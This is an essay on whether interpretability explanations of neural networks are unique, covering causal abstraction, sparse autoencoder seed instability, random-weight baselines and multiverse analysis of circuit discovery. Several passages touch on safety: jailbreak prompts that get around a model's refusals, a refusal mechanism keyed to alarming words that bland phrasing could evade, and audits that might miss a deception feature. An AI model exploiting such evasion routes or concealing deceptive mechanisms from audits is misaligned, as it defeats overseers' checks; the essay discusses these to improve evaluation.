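*Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers a theory of when an algorithm really describes a network, partly to guard against what it calls "just-so" stories. Under this theory, if researchers change something inside the network and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, it should match the result of making the corresponding change in the algorithm. An explanation that merely sounds right will usually fail this test.

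The test depends on which translations researchers allow. Features seldom sit in single neurons, so researchers usually recode a layer's activity before looking for the algorithm's steps in it. Most of them allow only linear recodings, typically rotations, which amount to looking at the same cloud of points from another angle. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any reversible recoding is allowed, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs the task, under these conditions:

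- It is possible to number the inputs one by one, as it is with sentences.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- Every layer has some pattern of activity that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network gets the task right.

These are not demanding. The third can fail in theory, but the group cites evidence that language models can produce all their outputs in practice.

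The recoding can work as a giant lookup table. Each input produces a different pattern of activity in the layer, so a complicated enough recoding can identify the input from that pattern and therefore determine what the algorithm would do with it. For any change to one of the algorithm's steps, there is also some pattern of activity in the layer that leads to the new answer, and the recoding can supply it. The match is perfect because the recoding itself works out what the algorithm would do.

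In the group's experiments, a network didn't have to be able to perform a task to match an algorithm for it. They took Pythia models, a family of small language models, and a simple algorithm for completing names, which checks whether the names in a sentence appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and answers accordingly. With an elaborate recoding, they got a perfect match between this algorithm and untrained models with random weights.

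They caution that a proof that a recoding exists doesn't mean that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples, and they describe the recoding in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. When they trained a recoding on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, the match largely broke down. As one Pythia model learned the task, the match with a linear recoding improved roughly in step with the model's performance, while an elaborate recoding fitted almost perfectly throughout. They are inclined to count this in favour of linear recodings, but admit that they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument.

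### Rocks, walls and calculators

Philosophers had a similar dispute about computation before language models existed. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object goes through the steps of every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between states by fixed rules. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes his theorem, which covers automata without input or output. The argument depends on how we label the object's physical states. A rock is in a slightly different physical state at each moment, so we can label its state in the first second as the automaton's first state, its state in the next second as the automaton's second state, and so on. If the automaton returns to an earlier state, we give two different states of the rock the same label.

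John Searle similarly argued in 1992 that for any program and any sufficiently complex object, there is some description under which the object is running the program. His example was a wall running a word processor. If this is right, a wall computes only relative to an observer who interprets it as computing, and he thought the same was true of brains and computers.

The usual reply is that Putnam's labels for the rock cover only what actually happened, not what the rock would have done with different inputs. A calculator that shows 9 when someone types 3 × 3 would have shown 20 if that person had typed 4 × 5. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) uses multiplication to argue that a physical system must also be able to give the right answers for inputs nobody entered.

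David Chalmers developed this reply in the 1990s. A program's state is usually a list of separate values, such as the digits in a calculator's memory, and Chalmers added the requirement that each value correspond to its own part of the physical system. The causal relations among those parts must also match the relations in the program. A rock labeled in Putnam's way has no part that someone could alter to change the second digit without changing the first.

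Interpretability researchers can check such requirements directly by rerunning a network with one part altered. The result by Sutter and colleagues is therefore worrying, because their recodings pass the standard tests of what would have happened under other inputs and interventions, yet still fit networks that cannot do the task. These tests only swap in activity that some input could have produced, so a stricter version of Chalmers's requirement might rule out more of the recodings. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* describes a similar rejoinder in the older debate. If philosophers may define a state however they like, even as a long list of unrelated alternatives, they can map the calculator's "what if" answers onto the rock as well. So there also has to be some limit on what counts as a state.

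Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build such a limit into their account. On their view, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of allowed recodings. In one of their example tasks, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious procedure checks each pair and compares the results. They describe a second circuit in which one part records whether the first pair matches and another computes the answer directly from all four objects. No part of this circuit records whether the second pair matches.

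But the two parts agree exactly when the second pair matches, so "whether the parts agree" can serve as the missing step. Under this recoding, the circuit does implement the obvious procedure. To intervene on that step, however, a researcher has to rewire parts of the circuit instead of just setting one value. Geiger and colleagues raise the worry that something is wrong with such a recoding, and they treat which recodings to allow as depending on what a computational explanation is for.

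This makes implementation relative, but not necessarily dependent on the observer. A car's speed is also relative, yet everyone who measures it relative to the road gets the same number. Similarly, once researchers have fixed the network, the algorithm and the class of recodings, it is a matter of fact whether the network implements the algorithm, though they still have to justify their choice of class.

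### Real mechanisms and real patterns

On the ontic view of explanation, which the philosopher Wesley Salmon defended, the causes themselves explain an event, whether or not anybody has described them. Other philosophers use "epistemic" for explanations meant to make something understandable or predictable, which may rely on convenient fictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the ontic view part of their definition of the field. They give the example of someone explaining that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This describes a chain of causes, but it is not an ontic explanation because the aether does not exist.

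A neural network has a unique set of causes at the lowest level, namely its weights, its input and every multiplication in between. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a full record of this calculation the "straightforward explanation". It is always available and always correct, but far too long to learn from. Rival explanations appear when researchers try to write a shorter one.

Carl Craver, who also defends the ontic view, has argued that the function of a mechanism's parts depends partly on perspective. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Both effects are real, but pumping counts as the heart's function only because someone is asking how the body circulates blood. A doctor with a stethoscope uses the noise instead. Similarly, head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small lowers the scores of certain words whoever studies it, but whether its function is to hedge a guess about a name or to suppress copying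 in general depends on which behaviour the researcher set out to explain.

Williams and colleagues go further and reject the search for a network's one true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and would expect different ones to suit different purposes, just as biologists study organs, cells and molecules without supposing that only one of these levels is the real mechanism. But accounts of an organ and of its cells can both be right because they describe different levels. That reasoning doesn't cover the thousands of explanations that Méloux and colleagues found when they deliberately looked for ones with the same purpose and the same way of simplifying the network.

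Daniel Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) offers a middle position. It proposes that a pattern is really in some data if it allows a shorter description than listing the data point by point, whether or not anyone notices it. But two people may find different patterns in the same data, one simple with many exceptions and the other more complicated with fewer. Dennett saw no reason why only one of them should be real. Elimadi's smaller and larger circuits for name completion seem to be such a pair, so it would be odd to insist that only one is real.

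Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that handles new cases well must have learned real structure from its training data, and that an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of this structure exists before any researcher looks for it. They call this account the "ur-explanation", hold that it is unique, and see the researcher's job as extracting it. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's activity at each layer, not just its final output.

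Ayonrinde and Jaburi support this with an argument philosophers have long used about science. If our best theories were badly wrong, their accurate predictions would be a miracle, so they are probably at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument to the network, which predicts its data well, and then to the researcher's explanation. If an explanation predicts the activity at each layer and its features respond properly to interventions, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation had nothing to do with the ur-explanation.

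This is a decent argument that a successful explanation describes something real. It is a much weaker argument that there is only one such thing, because several different explanations can each be roughly true. Success also becomes less remarkable as people try more explanations. If a researcher proposes one algorithm and it predicts every layer, its success is unlikely to be luck, but a good score is expected when a computer tries an enormous number of recodings and keeps the best. Sutter and colleagues got a good score this way from networks with nothing to explain.

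Ayonrinde and Jaburi can answer that logic gates are too crude to be faithful, since they leave out most of the neuron's activity. That is true of the XOR readings. But only the full record of the calculation matches the activity completely, so every useful explanation leaves something out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right amount to leave out depends on what people want the explanation for and which concepts they already have. So even if there is a unique ur-explanation, observers may extract different versions of it.

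### Stricter criteria

The obvious response to the proof by Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple recodings. There is some independent reason to favour linear ones, because the next stage of a system can easily use information in linear form. Linear recodings have also done well in practice. Geiger and colleagues report that, in a network that had learned the task with two pairs, no grouping of neurons matched the obvious procedure, but rotating one layer's activity was enough to reveal it.

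Researchers who assume linearity will miss any mechanism that isn't linear. Small recurrent networks can store a sequence of symbols in "onion" form, where the direction of the activity encodes the kind of symbol and the magnitude encodes its position. No linear recoding separates the two. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but Sutter and colleagues thought the evidence for non-linear coding in neural networks in general was already strong. Assuming linearity is reasonable for someone who wants to understand a typical model, but riskier for someone who has to rule out a hidden mechanism.

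Restricting the recodings also doesn't change the XOR results, because those explanations used nothing more complex than a threshold on a neuron's activity or a division of neurons into groups. Banning elaborate recodings prevents every explanation from fitting every network, but it doesn't narrow several good explanations down to one.

Testing explanations on data that played no part in finding them helps more. The recoding that worked for one set of names failed for another, and a team with different preferences would have seen the same failure in the network's behaviour. This weakens the argument that the observer must choose the explanation whenever several meet the criteria. Sometimes researchers have not yet run the experiment that would rule out all but one.

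Simplicity is a less reliable guide. Méloux and colleagues found that it could not single out one explanation in their networks, and they ask why anybody should dismiss a completely different account because it needs one more neuron. Preferring simpler descriptions can also affect what counts as an error. Suppose a network that compares facial expressions treats two different ones as the same. An exact description would include this exception as part of what the network computes, while a simpler one would say that the network compares expressions and got this pair wrong. Geiger and colleagues point out that we can only speak of a network misrepresenting something if we sometimes prefer the simpler and less accurate description. Whether a false answer counts as an error may therefore depend on how much accuracy the person describing the network is willing to give up for simplicity.

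### Settling for prediction and control

A pragmatist would say that none of this matters if the explanation works. If two accounts of a network both let engineers predict and change its answers, engineers can use whichever they find easier. Méloux and colleagues take this option seriously, and a group led by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued in 2025 for judging interpretability by its success on well-chosen practical tasks.

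Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that success on a practical task is informative only if it carries over to other cases, and that it often does not. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that disappear when somebody rephrases the question, and classifiers that read a concept from a model's activity but fail on a different kind of text. Two explanations can fit every test so far and still predict different results on the next one. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests in testing, and one team thinks it recognises danger while another thinks it reacts to a list of alarming words. Both accounts may predict every refusal in the test set. But if a user asks for something dangerous in bland language, the first account predicts a refusal and the second does not. A safety team most needs to know which account is right in such cases.

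Pragmatism is therefore sensible where mistakes do little harm and engineers can see them quickly. It is harder to defend for rare failures, because nobody has experience of them and engineers have to rely on the explanation instead.

### Claiming what the surviving explanations share

The remaining response is to report only what all the surviving explanations have in common, instead of seeking a single one. Joshi and colleagues make this precise. They say researchers should first state the estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it. Researchers should then work out the equivalence class, the set of hypotheses their experiments cannot tell apart. If the estimand has the same value for every hypothesis in the class, the evidence identifies it, even though the evidence doesn't determine which hypothesis is true.

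Researchers can rely on what all 85 circuits have in common without choosing among them. Every working circuit for XOR has to include both inputs, so anyone can say that the network needs both. If some middle neuron also appeared in all of them, researchers could call it essential without deciding whether it was an AND or an OR gate.

The size of the class depends on what researchers can do to the network. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart by sight or weight, but a magnet separates them. Similarly, researchers may be unable to tell a model's sentiment feature from its topic feature if the two always change together in their texts. They can tell them apart by finding texts in which only one changes.

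Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung causal ladder to match claims to experiments. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests, but that users sometimes "jailbreak" with prompts designed to get around its refusals.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the activity at this layer predict refusal? | Researchers can read refusal from this layer | Whether the model uses that activity to refuse |
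| Intervention | Does changing the activity change how often the model refuses? | Changes here affect refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only refusal mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have caused a refusal? | This change would have caused a refusal on that run | Whether the same change works on other prompts |

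Evidence from a lower rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. For example, a classifier may read parts of speech from a language model's activity very accurately, but similar classifiers can score well on labels that researchers assigned at random. Joshi and colleagues also cite work by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who found in 2021 that how accurately a classifier could read a property did not correlate with how much the model relied on that property.

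Counterfactual claims are easier to test in a network than in medicine. A doctor cannot go back and give the same patient the other drug on the same day, but a researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed. The rerun does not determine which other activations to hold fixed, or whether the new activation is a fair version of "the refusal feature, switched on". Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims need a model of the system that specifies what stays the same. Two teams could do the rerun correctly and still disagree because they held different things fixed, but each could check the other's result by adopting the other's assumptions.

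Some claims require a smaller equivalence class than others. Joshi and colleagues suggest that finding a group of directions that together control refusal may be enough to steer a model towards refusal, even if nobody can say what each direction does. Editing a single fact requires isolating the individual feature. Evidence therefore does not always have to select one explanation. If every explanation in the class has the same implication for a claim, competent researchers who use the same experiments and the same assumptions about what counts as an explanation will reach the same conclusion about that claim.

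The explanations may have little in common. In the worst case they agree only on the network's outputs, which anyone could observe without looking inside. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Physicists work without deciding between them, but they can prove that the two versions agree everywhere. Nobody has such a proof for two accounts of why a language model refuses a request.

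The difference matters most for negative findings. To show that a certain group of features influences refusal, a developer needs the surviving explanations to agree on that influence, and interventions can provide much of the evidence. But to show that a model has no mechanism for deception, the developer must rule out every explanation that includes one. If one such explanation fits all the experiments, the question remains open, even if the developer's own explanation fits just as well and is simpler.

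## Objectivity as mechanical procedure

When several explanations fit the same evidence, somebody has to choose which one to report, and a developer might hand that choice to a program. Existing programs can search a network for the circuit behind a behaviour and split the network's activity into features, and a language model can write the labels. The argument for automating the choice is that if no person intervenes between the network and the report, no observer is left to bias the result.

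The strongest version of this argument allows that the programs may be biased. A program applies the same rule to every network, even when the result is unwelcome. Anyone with the code can look for its weaknesses and allow for them, whereas a researcher who quietly drops an awkward feature may leave no trace. Nineteenth-century scientists who preferred photographs to drawings hoped for much the same thing.

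### The case for rules over judgment

Galison, in *Algorists Dream of Objectivity*, uses "algorist" for someone who thinks that human judgment violates what it means to be objective. His main example is a 1996 review by two psychologists, William Grove and Paul Meehl, of a long dispute over whether to use clinical prediction, in which an expert studies a case and forms an opinion, or statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines facts about the case in a fixed way. They found that statistical prediction was at least as accurate as the expert in 128 of 136 studies, in fields from sentencing to psychiatry. They listed seventeen bad reasons for sticking with the expert, such as fear of losing one's job to a machine, and concluded that withholding the better method was immoral.

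The count includes ties, but the record is still impressive, and it has influenced public policy. Anne Milgram, a former attorney general of New Jersey, complained that judges assessed risk subjectively, like old-fashioned baseball scouts. Her team examined more than 900 risk factors for crime and failure to appear in court and picked the nine that predicted best. She wanted judges to combine the resulting score with their own judgment.

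Researchers could establish this record only because they could check the expert's and the formula's predictions against what later happened. People who label features can seldom check their labels this way, so the success of statistical prediction is good evidence for automatic interpretability only where researchers have a comparable answer to check against, for instance because they planted the mechanism themselves.

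Galison raises a different objection, that sciences that tried to eliminate judgment often had to bring it back. From the 1930s, for example, astronomers found that trained observers sorted the spectra of stars more accurately and more repeatably than any set of rules. Rules are supposed to be best at repeatability, so it is worth checking whether interpretability programs have it.

### From activations to a scored label

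Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used a typical automatic pipeline:

1. Run a language model on a large body of text, here 100 million tokens, and record its activity at one layer.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these records. The group gave it 64 times as many features as there were numbers in the model's activity for one token, and let 32 of them be active at once.
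3. For each feature, have a second language model write an automatic label from the passages that activate it most strongly.
4. Give the label and a fresh set of passages to a language model, without the activations, and ask it to predict where the feature is active.
5. Compare the predictions with the recorded activity to get a score.

The last two steps can be done in several ways. In simulation scoring, the original method, the model predicts how active the feature is on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values. This takes a lot of computation, so researchers often give the model an easier task. In detection scoring, the model picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, a program marks some tokens in each passage, and the model judges whether the marked tokens activate the feature. Heap's group summarised the answers on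 a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect answers score 1.

Scoring a label by its predictions is an improvement on having a researcher read twenty passages and decide whether the label fits, because the score doesn't depend on anyone's approval. If a label mentions percent signs and the feature responds to something else, its predictions will be wrong. But even a perfect score doesn't show that the network uses the feature.

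The choice of text affects the result too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers trained autoencoders on the same model with different kinds of text. A "refusal" feature identified from chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text. A developer monitoring refusals would therefore get a different tool depending on the autoencoder's training text.

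### The same data with a different random start

A sparse autoencoder begins training with random numbers, and an arbitrary integer called the seed sets them. Analysts have no reason to prefer one seed to another, so changing the seed is one of the least demanding tests of a procedure.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test on one layer of Pythia-160M. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed. The features come out in no particular order, so a program paired each feature in one autoencoder with a partner in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. It did this once using the direction that activates each feature and once using the direction the feature adds when the autoencoder rebuilds the activity.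 They called a feature shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction.

By this definition, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Meta's larger Llama 3 8B model shared 30%.

Training more autoencoders reduces the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features had no match in any of the other eight, and the trend fitted a curve that levels off above zero better than one that keeps falling towards zero. Some unmatched features were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its nearest partner in the other autoencoder responded to odd characters inside longer words. Matched features had better labels on average, but anyone who had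 trained only the other autoencoder would have missed this readable feature.

Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same result when they let several features share a partner, so strict pairing was probably not hiding many matches. They also found that the similarities fell into two groups, one high and one low, so even if the 0.7 cut-off is arbitrary, it doesn't separate nearly identical cases. One autoencoder could still divide a feature into several pieces that the other keeps whole. The two dictionaries would then describe much the same activity in different ways, which would be enough for an engineer who only wants to rebuild the activity but not for an auditor who is looking for a particular feature.

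Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. Older designs were more stable, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features survived a change of seed, though with smaller dictionaries. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding more features reduced it. A developer could therefore choose a more stable design. But stability is easy to achieve if nothing else is required, since a program that printed the same list of features for every network would be perfectly stable.

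Fixing the seed makes each run repeatable, but it can conceal how much the results depend on that seed. Google DeepMind used one seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Another group then found that features in neighbouring layers of those models matched well, and Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depends on the shared seed. If they are right, researchers who use the collection could mistake an effect of the arbitrarily chosen seed for a property of the network.

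They conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up a network's activity, but not a complete list of the features the network uses. If a developer searched one dictionary for deception and found nothing, another run might still have produced a feature worth worrying about. The 30% figure is not the chance of finding such a feature, because important features could be more stable than average, but a single run can't show whether they are.

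### The same network with different defensible settings

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, repeats a distinction between two kinds of reproducibility. Results reproducibility means that repeating a method gives statistically similar numbers. Inferential reproducibility means that researchers reach the same conclusion when they vary the set-up. An auditor is interested in the conclusion and may not use the developer's settings.

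Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how far two competent analysts would agree about how a network works if they used the same software with different reasonable settings. The network was GPT-2 Small, and the task was the familiar one of completing a sentence with the right name. The software came from Miller and colleagues, who had earlier shown that a circuit's score depends on how researchers measure it.

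Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation:

| Choice | What it determines | Options | Flip rate if everyone makes the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | How to measure a circuit's performance | 4 | 0.5939 |
| Ablation operator | What to do with activity outside the circuit | 7 | 0.7014 |
| Discovery objective | How to rank connections by importance | 7 | 0.7018 |
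| Threshold | Where to stop adding connections | 3 | 0.7070 |
| Corruption | Which altered sentences to compare with | 4 | 0.7092 |
| Prompt variant | How to word the test sentences | 2 | 0.7232 |
| Seed | Which test sentences to sample | 5 | 0.7307 |

Two of the ablation operators don't use altered sentences, so the options combine into 18,480 specifications, each a complete set of choices for an analysis. Before the main run, Mahale published a time-stamped plan and drafted an abstract for each of the two possible outcomes, so that neither could later be presented as a surprise. One of the seven discovery objectives then crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the specification's own threshold, and 8,279 did not.

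A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement like those a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. Each statement gave the part of the network that contributed most (early, middle or late layers) and the size of the circuit (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale did not use a language model for this step, because variation in its output would have been impossible to separate from variation in the circuits.

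The flip rate is the probability that two specifications drawn at random lead to different statements. If N specifications produce a circuit and n_c of them lead to statement c, then

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where the sum runs over all the statements. The fraction is the chance that the two agree. All nine possible statements turned up, so the flip rate would have been about 0.89 if they had been equally common. It was 0.7316, which means that two analysts who picked their settings at random would disagree almost three times in four. The most common statement, with 41% of specifications, was that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers and a distributed circuit. The next, with 28%, was that it depends mainly on late layers and a sparse one.

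#### Why fixing the metric is not enough

The choice of metric affected the flip rate most, but if every analyst had used the same metric, the rate would have fallen by only 0.1377, to 0.5939. Analysts could still differ on six other choices. No other choice, fixed by itself, reduced the rate by much more than 0.03.

The seven reductions add up to about 0.25. Fixing all seven choices at once would reduce the flip rate to zero, because only one specification would be left. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from combinations of choices. The same ablation operator may lead to one statement with one kind of altered sentence and a different statement with another kind. A standards body can't remove such disagreement by fixing one setting at a time and expecting the gains to add up.

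A mechanical procedure could also easily standardise the wrong setting. The combination of ablation operator and altered sentences accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, and the metric for 0.7%. Someone looking only at the circuits would therefore standardise the operator, even though the operator hardly affects how often the statements differ.

#### How much the flip rate exaggerates

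Size explains a good deal of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate fell to 0.2746. Random circuits of matching size had a rate of 0.4230, so the software did better than chance. With size also removed from the statement, analysts would still have disagreed in 27% of cases about which part of the network was responsible. This average understates the disagreement among smaller circuits, because every circuit with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement. All the remaining disagreement came from circuits with 2,000 or fewer.

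Mahale tested whether the different circuits are versions of one mechanism, which would make the disagreement superficial, by checking which sentences each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of sentences, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.015, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means complete agreement. The circuits were also mostly different parts of the network, with the median pair sharing only 4% of their combined connections.

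The weakest part of the study is its assumption that analysts choose settings at random. Real researchers would probably use popular combinations far more often than unusual ones. Over half of the surviving specifications also used the same metric, comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit and almost never failed the threshold rule. The 0.7316 figure therefore describes one set of possible analyses rather than analysts working today. That set is also incomplete because Mahale could include only the methods that the software offered. The study covers only one small model and one task. As of August 2026, Mahale had planned to repeat it on Pythia-160M but had not yet done so.

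### Networks that have learned nothing

Even if a pipeline gives the same answer under every seed and setting, that answer may describe something other than what the network has learned. A good way to check is to run the pipeline on an untrained network.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by randomising the network's weights. These maps highlight the parts of an input, such as an image, that supposedly matter most to a network's answer. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recount that the maps could still look plausible after the randomisation. A person sees the outline of a bird in the map and thinks the network has recognised one, but the outline comes from the photograph.

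Heap and colleagues applied the same test to sparse autoencoders and automatic labels, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same average and spread. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers the model first uses to represent each token, and randomised the rest. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise for every token, so repeated words had no consistent pattern to find.

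In the largest model, the labels scored about as well for the randomised networks as for the trained one, while the control stayed near chance. Several other common measures of autoencoder quality gave similar results. A high average label score is therefore not enough to show that the features come from anything the model learned.

The scoring worked correctly on the randomised networks. Their features tended to respond to one token or a few, and a label that names the token predicts such a feature very well. Heap and colleagues suspect that this structure comes partly from language itself, in which any particular concept appears rarely, and that a random network preserves or even amplifies it. If so, an autoencoder may be accurately describing a network that does very little. In the later layers of the trained networks, features responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect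 of more abstract concepts, but the scores did not capture this difference.

Autoencoders have done better in other tests. In an earlier study of one-layer models, label scores did separate trained from random networks, and the gap was clearer in Heap's smaller models than in the larger ones. Researchers also found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Chess notation doesn't directly encode concepts such as a fork, so a random network has less to pass on. It would be wrong to conclude that autoencoders find only noise, but a good average score isn't enough to show that they have found anything beyond what is already in the text.

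Classifiers that read a property from a network's activity have the same weakness. Méloux and colleagues randomised BERT, a language model, gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, and trained a simple classifier on its activity. The classifier could tell positive from negative reviews better than chance, even though BERT no longer contained anything it had learned.

### The dead salmon and the seventy teams

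In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead 18-inch salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. The scanner's images are divided into small cubes called voxels, and the researchers tested each voxel for a difference between the photograph and rest periods. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the test, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

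Each voxel had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the test by luck, so about eight of the 8,064 should pass in any dead fish. Noisy voxels also tended to lie close together, which made the result look more like a brain region. No voxels passed after standard corrections for the number of tests, even with a much looser threshold.

Nobody's wishes had influenced this result, and anyone who reran the uncorrected analysis on the scan would have found the same 16 voxels. The remedy Bennett and colleagues proposed was also mechanical: a correction for the number of tests, which most software already offered. The result therefore counts against the uncorrected analysis, not against mechanical procedures in general. Méloux and colleagues think interpretability has a harder problem, because its false findings also arise when several explanations fit the same network, and such a correction can't choose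 among them.

Researchers have also measured how much results depend on the analyst in brain imaging. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions. The teams had up to 100 days to say whether the scans supported each of nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. They used whatever methods they normally used, and no two teams chose the same workflow.

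On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority. At most 50% can disagree with the majority on a yes-or-no question, so this is close to halfway between complete agreement and random answers. The teams largely agreed about four of the hypotheses. On each of the other five, between 21% and 37% reported an effect.

These figures imply that two randomly chosen teams would have disagreed on roughly three questions in ten. Mahale's simplest statement, which had only two possible values, differed in 39.5% of pairs. The comparison is rough, because one figure is about brains and the other about GPT-2, but it suggests an answer to the objection that real analysts don't choose settings at random. The imaging teams chose theirs carefully, and nearly all had published this kind of work before, yet they disagreed almost as often.

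Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also looked for the step that caused the disagreement. Many teams had produced similar maps of brain activity before choosing a threshold to separate active from inactive areas. So the researchers applied one threshold and one definition of each brain region to all the maps. The answers varied about as much as before, so, as with Mahale's metric, standardising the most suspect step did not solve the problem.

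When the researchers combined the same maps statistically, however, they found active regions that the teams' results jointly supported for eight of the nine hypotheses. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that much apparent disagreement in brain imaging comes from hiding everything below the threshold, since two teams with nearly identical results can fall on opposite sides of it. The paper recommends showing the weaker results in fainter colours. An interpretability team could similarly publish the importance of every connection instead of only the ones it kept, so readers could see whether two different circuits came from nearly the same ranking.

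### Baselines, preregistration and reporting every setting

A randomised baseline is the most direct remedy for dead-salmon results. Researchers run the same pipeline on many copies of the network with random weights and ask how often a copy does as well as the real one. Méloux and colleagues turn this into a formal test. If B is the number of random copies and b of them score at least as high as the trained network, then

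p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

and a small p means that random weights seldom do as well.

The test compared trained BERT with 20 random copies. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing at telling positive from negative reviews, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. The test does not reject every finding, since a classifier that predicts the locations of places did better on the final layers of Pythia-160M than on random copies of that model.

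With 20 copies, though, p can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048. A single lucky copy raises it to 0.095, above the usual 0.05 limit. The result for film reviews may therefore partly reflect the small number of copies, especially since the later layers were diverging from the random ones. More copies would fix this, but they could take a lot of compute for a very large model. Méloux and colleagues themselves call beating a random network "a very low bar". A network that passes has learned something relevant to the finding, but the label on the feature may still be wrong.

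If researchers preregister their settings before they see the results, they can't try fifty combinations and report the one they like. But preregistration does not make different teams choose the same settings, as Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues point out, so each of the 70 teams could have registered its plan and still disagreed with the others. It is also harder to enforce for networks than for medical trials. A developer has the model on its own computers and can run the whole analysis in private before registering it, which a drug company can't do with a trial. Registration is more convincing if somebody else chooses the settings, or if the developer has to commit to them before it finishes training the model.

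The third remedy, called multiverse analysis, is to run every defensible analysis and report how often each conclusion comes up. Mahale proposes a rule for using it in regulation. A company would list the settings a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publish the code that turns a circuit into a statement. It could then file the most common statement only if that statement came up in a fixed share of the analyses. The lowest threshold Mahale considered was 80%, and the most common statement about GPT-2 Small came up in 41%.

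This means a regulator need not decide which setting is right, but somebody still has to decide which settings are defensible, and that decision affects the percentages. If a list has five variants of one method and one of another, the first method counts five times as much. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* states that such an analysis assumes every pipeline is correct. In the imaging study, four teams had failed to separate the effect of a possible gain from general activity during the task, and their maps came out nearly reversed for two of the hypotheses. Counting those teams' maps as defensible results would have been a mistake, and people had to examine the methods to discover the problem.

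Agreement across settings can also mislead, since all the settings might rely on the same flawed assumption, for example that the mechanism consists of attention heads and blocks of neurons rather than directions spread across them. Reporting every setting is most useful when the results disagree, because the disagreement shows that the findings depend on the analyst's choices, which a single run would have hidden.

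### What a fixed procedure secures

Méloux and colleagues offer the best philosophical defence of procedure. They accept that people choose what to ask about a network, which kinds of explanation to allow and how to measure an explanation's errors. They argue that once people have made those choices, finding the best explanation is an objective problem whose answer depends on the network and the task rather than on who solves it. This seems right, but they add that the answer is unique only if it is identifiable, which it usually isn't for the questions researchers commonly ask.

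A standards body could still force agreement by fixing all the settings. This would make the analysts interchangeable, but the standards body would then be choosing the explanation. With one set of Mahale's options, every analyst would report that GPT-2 Small completes names mainly with its early layers, and with another, mainly with its late layers. The flip rate would be zero either way, and a reader who saw only one standard would have no reason to suspect the other answer.

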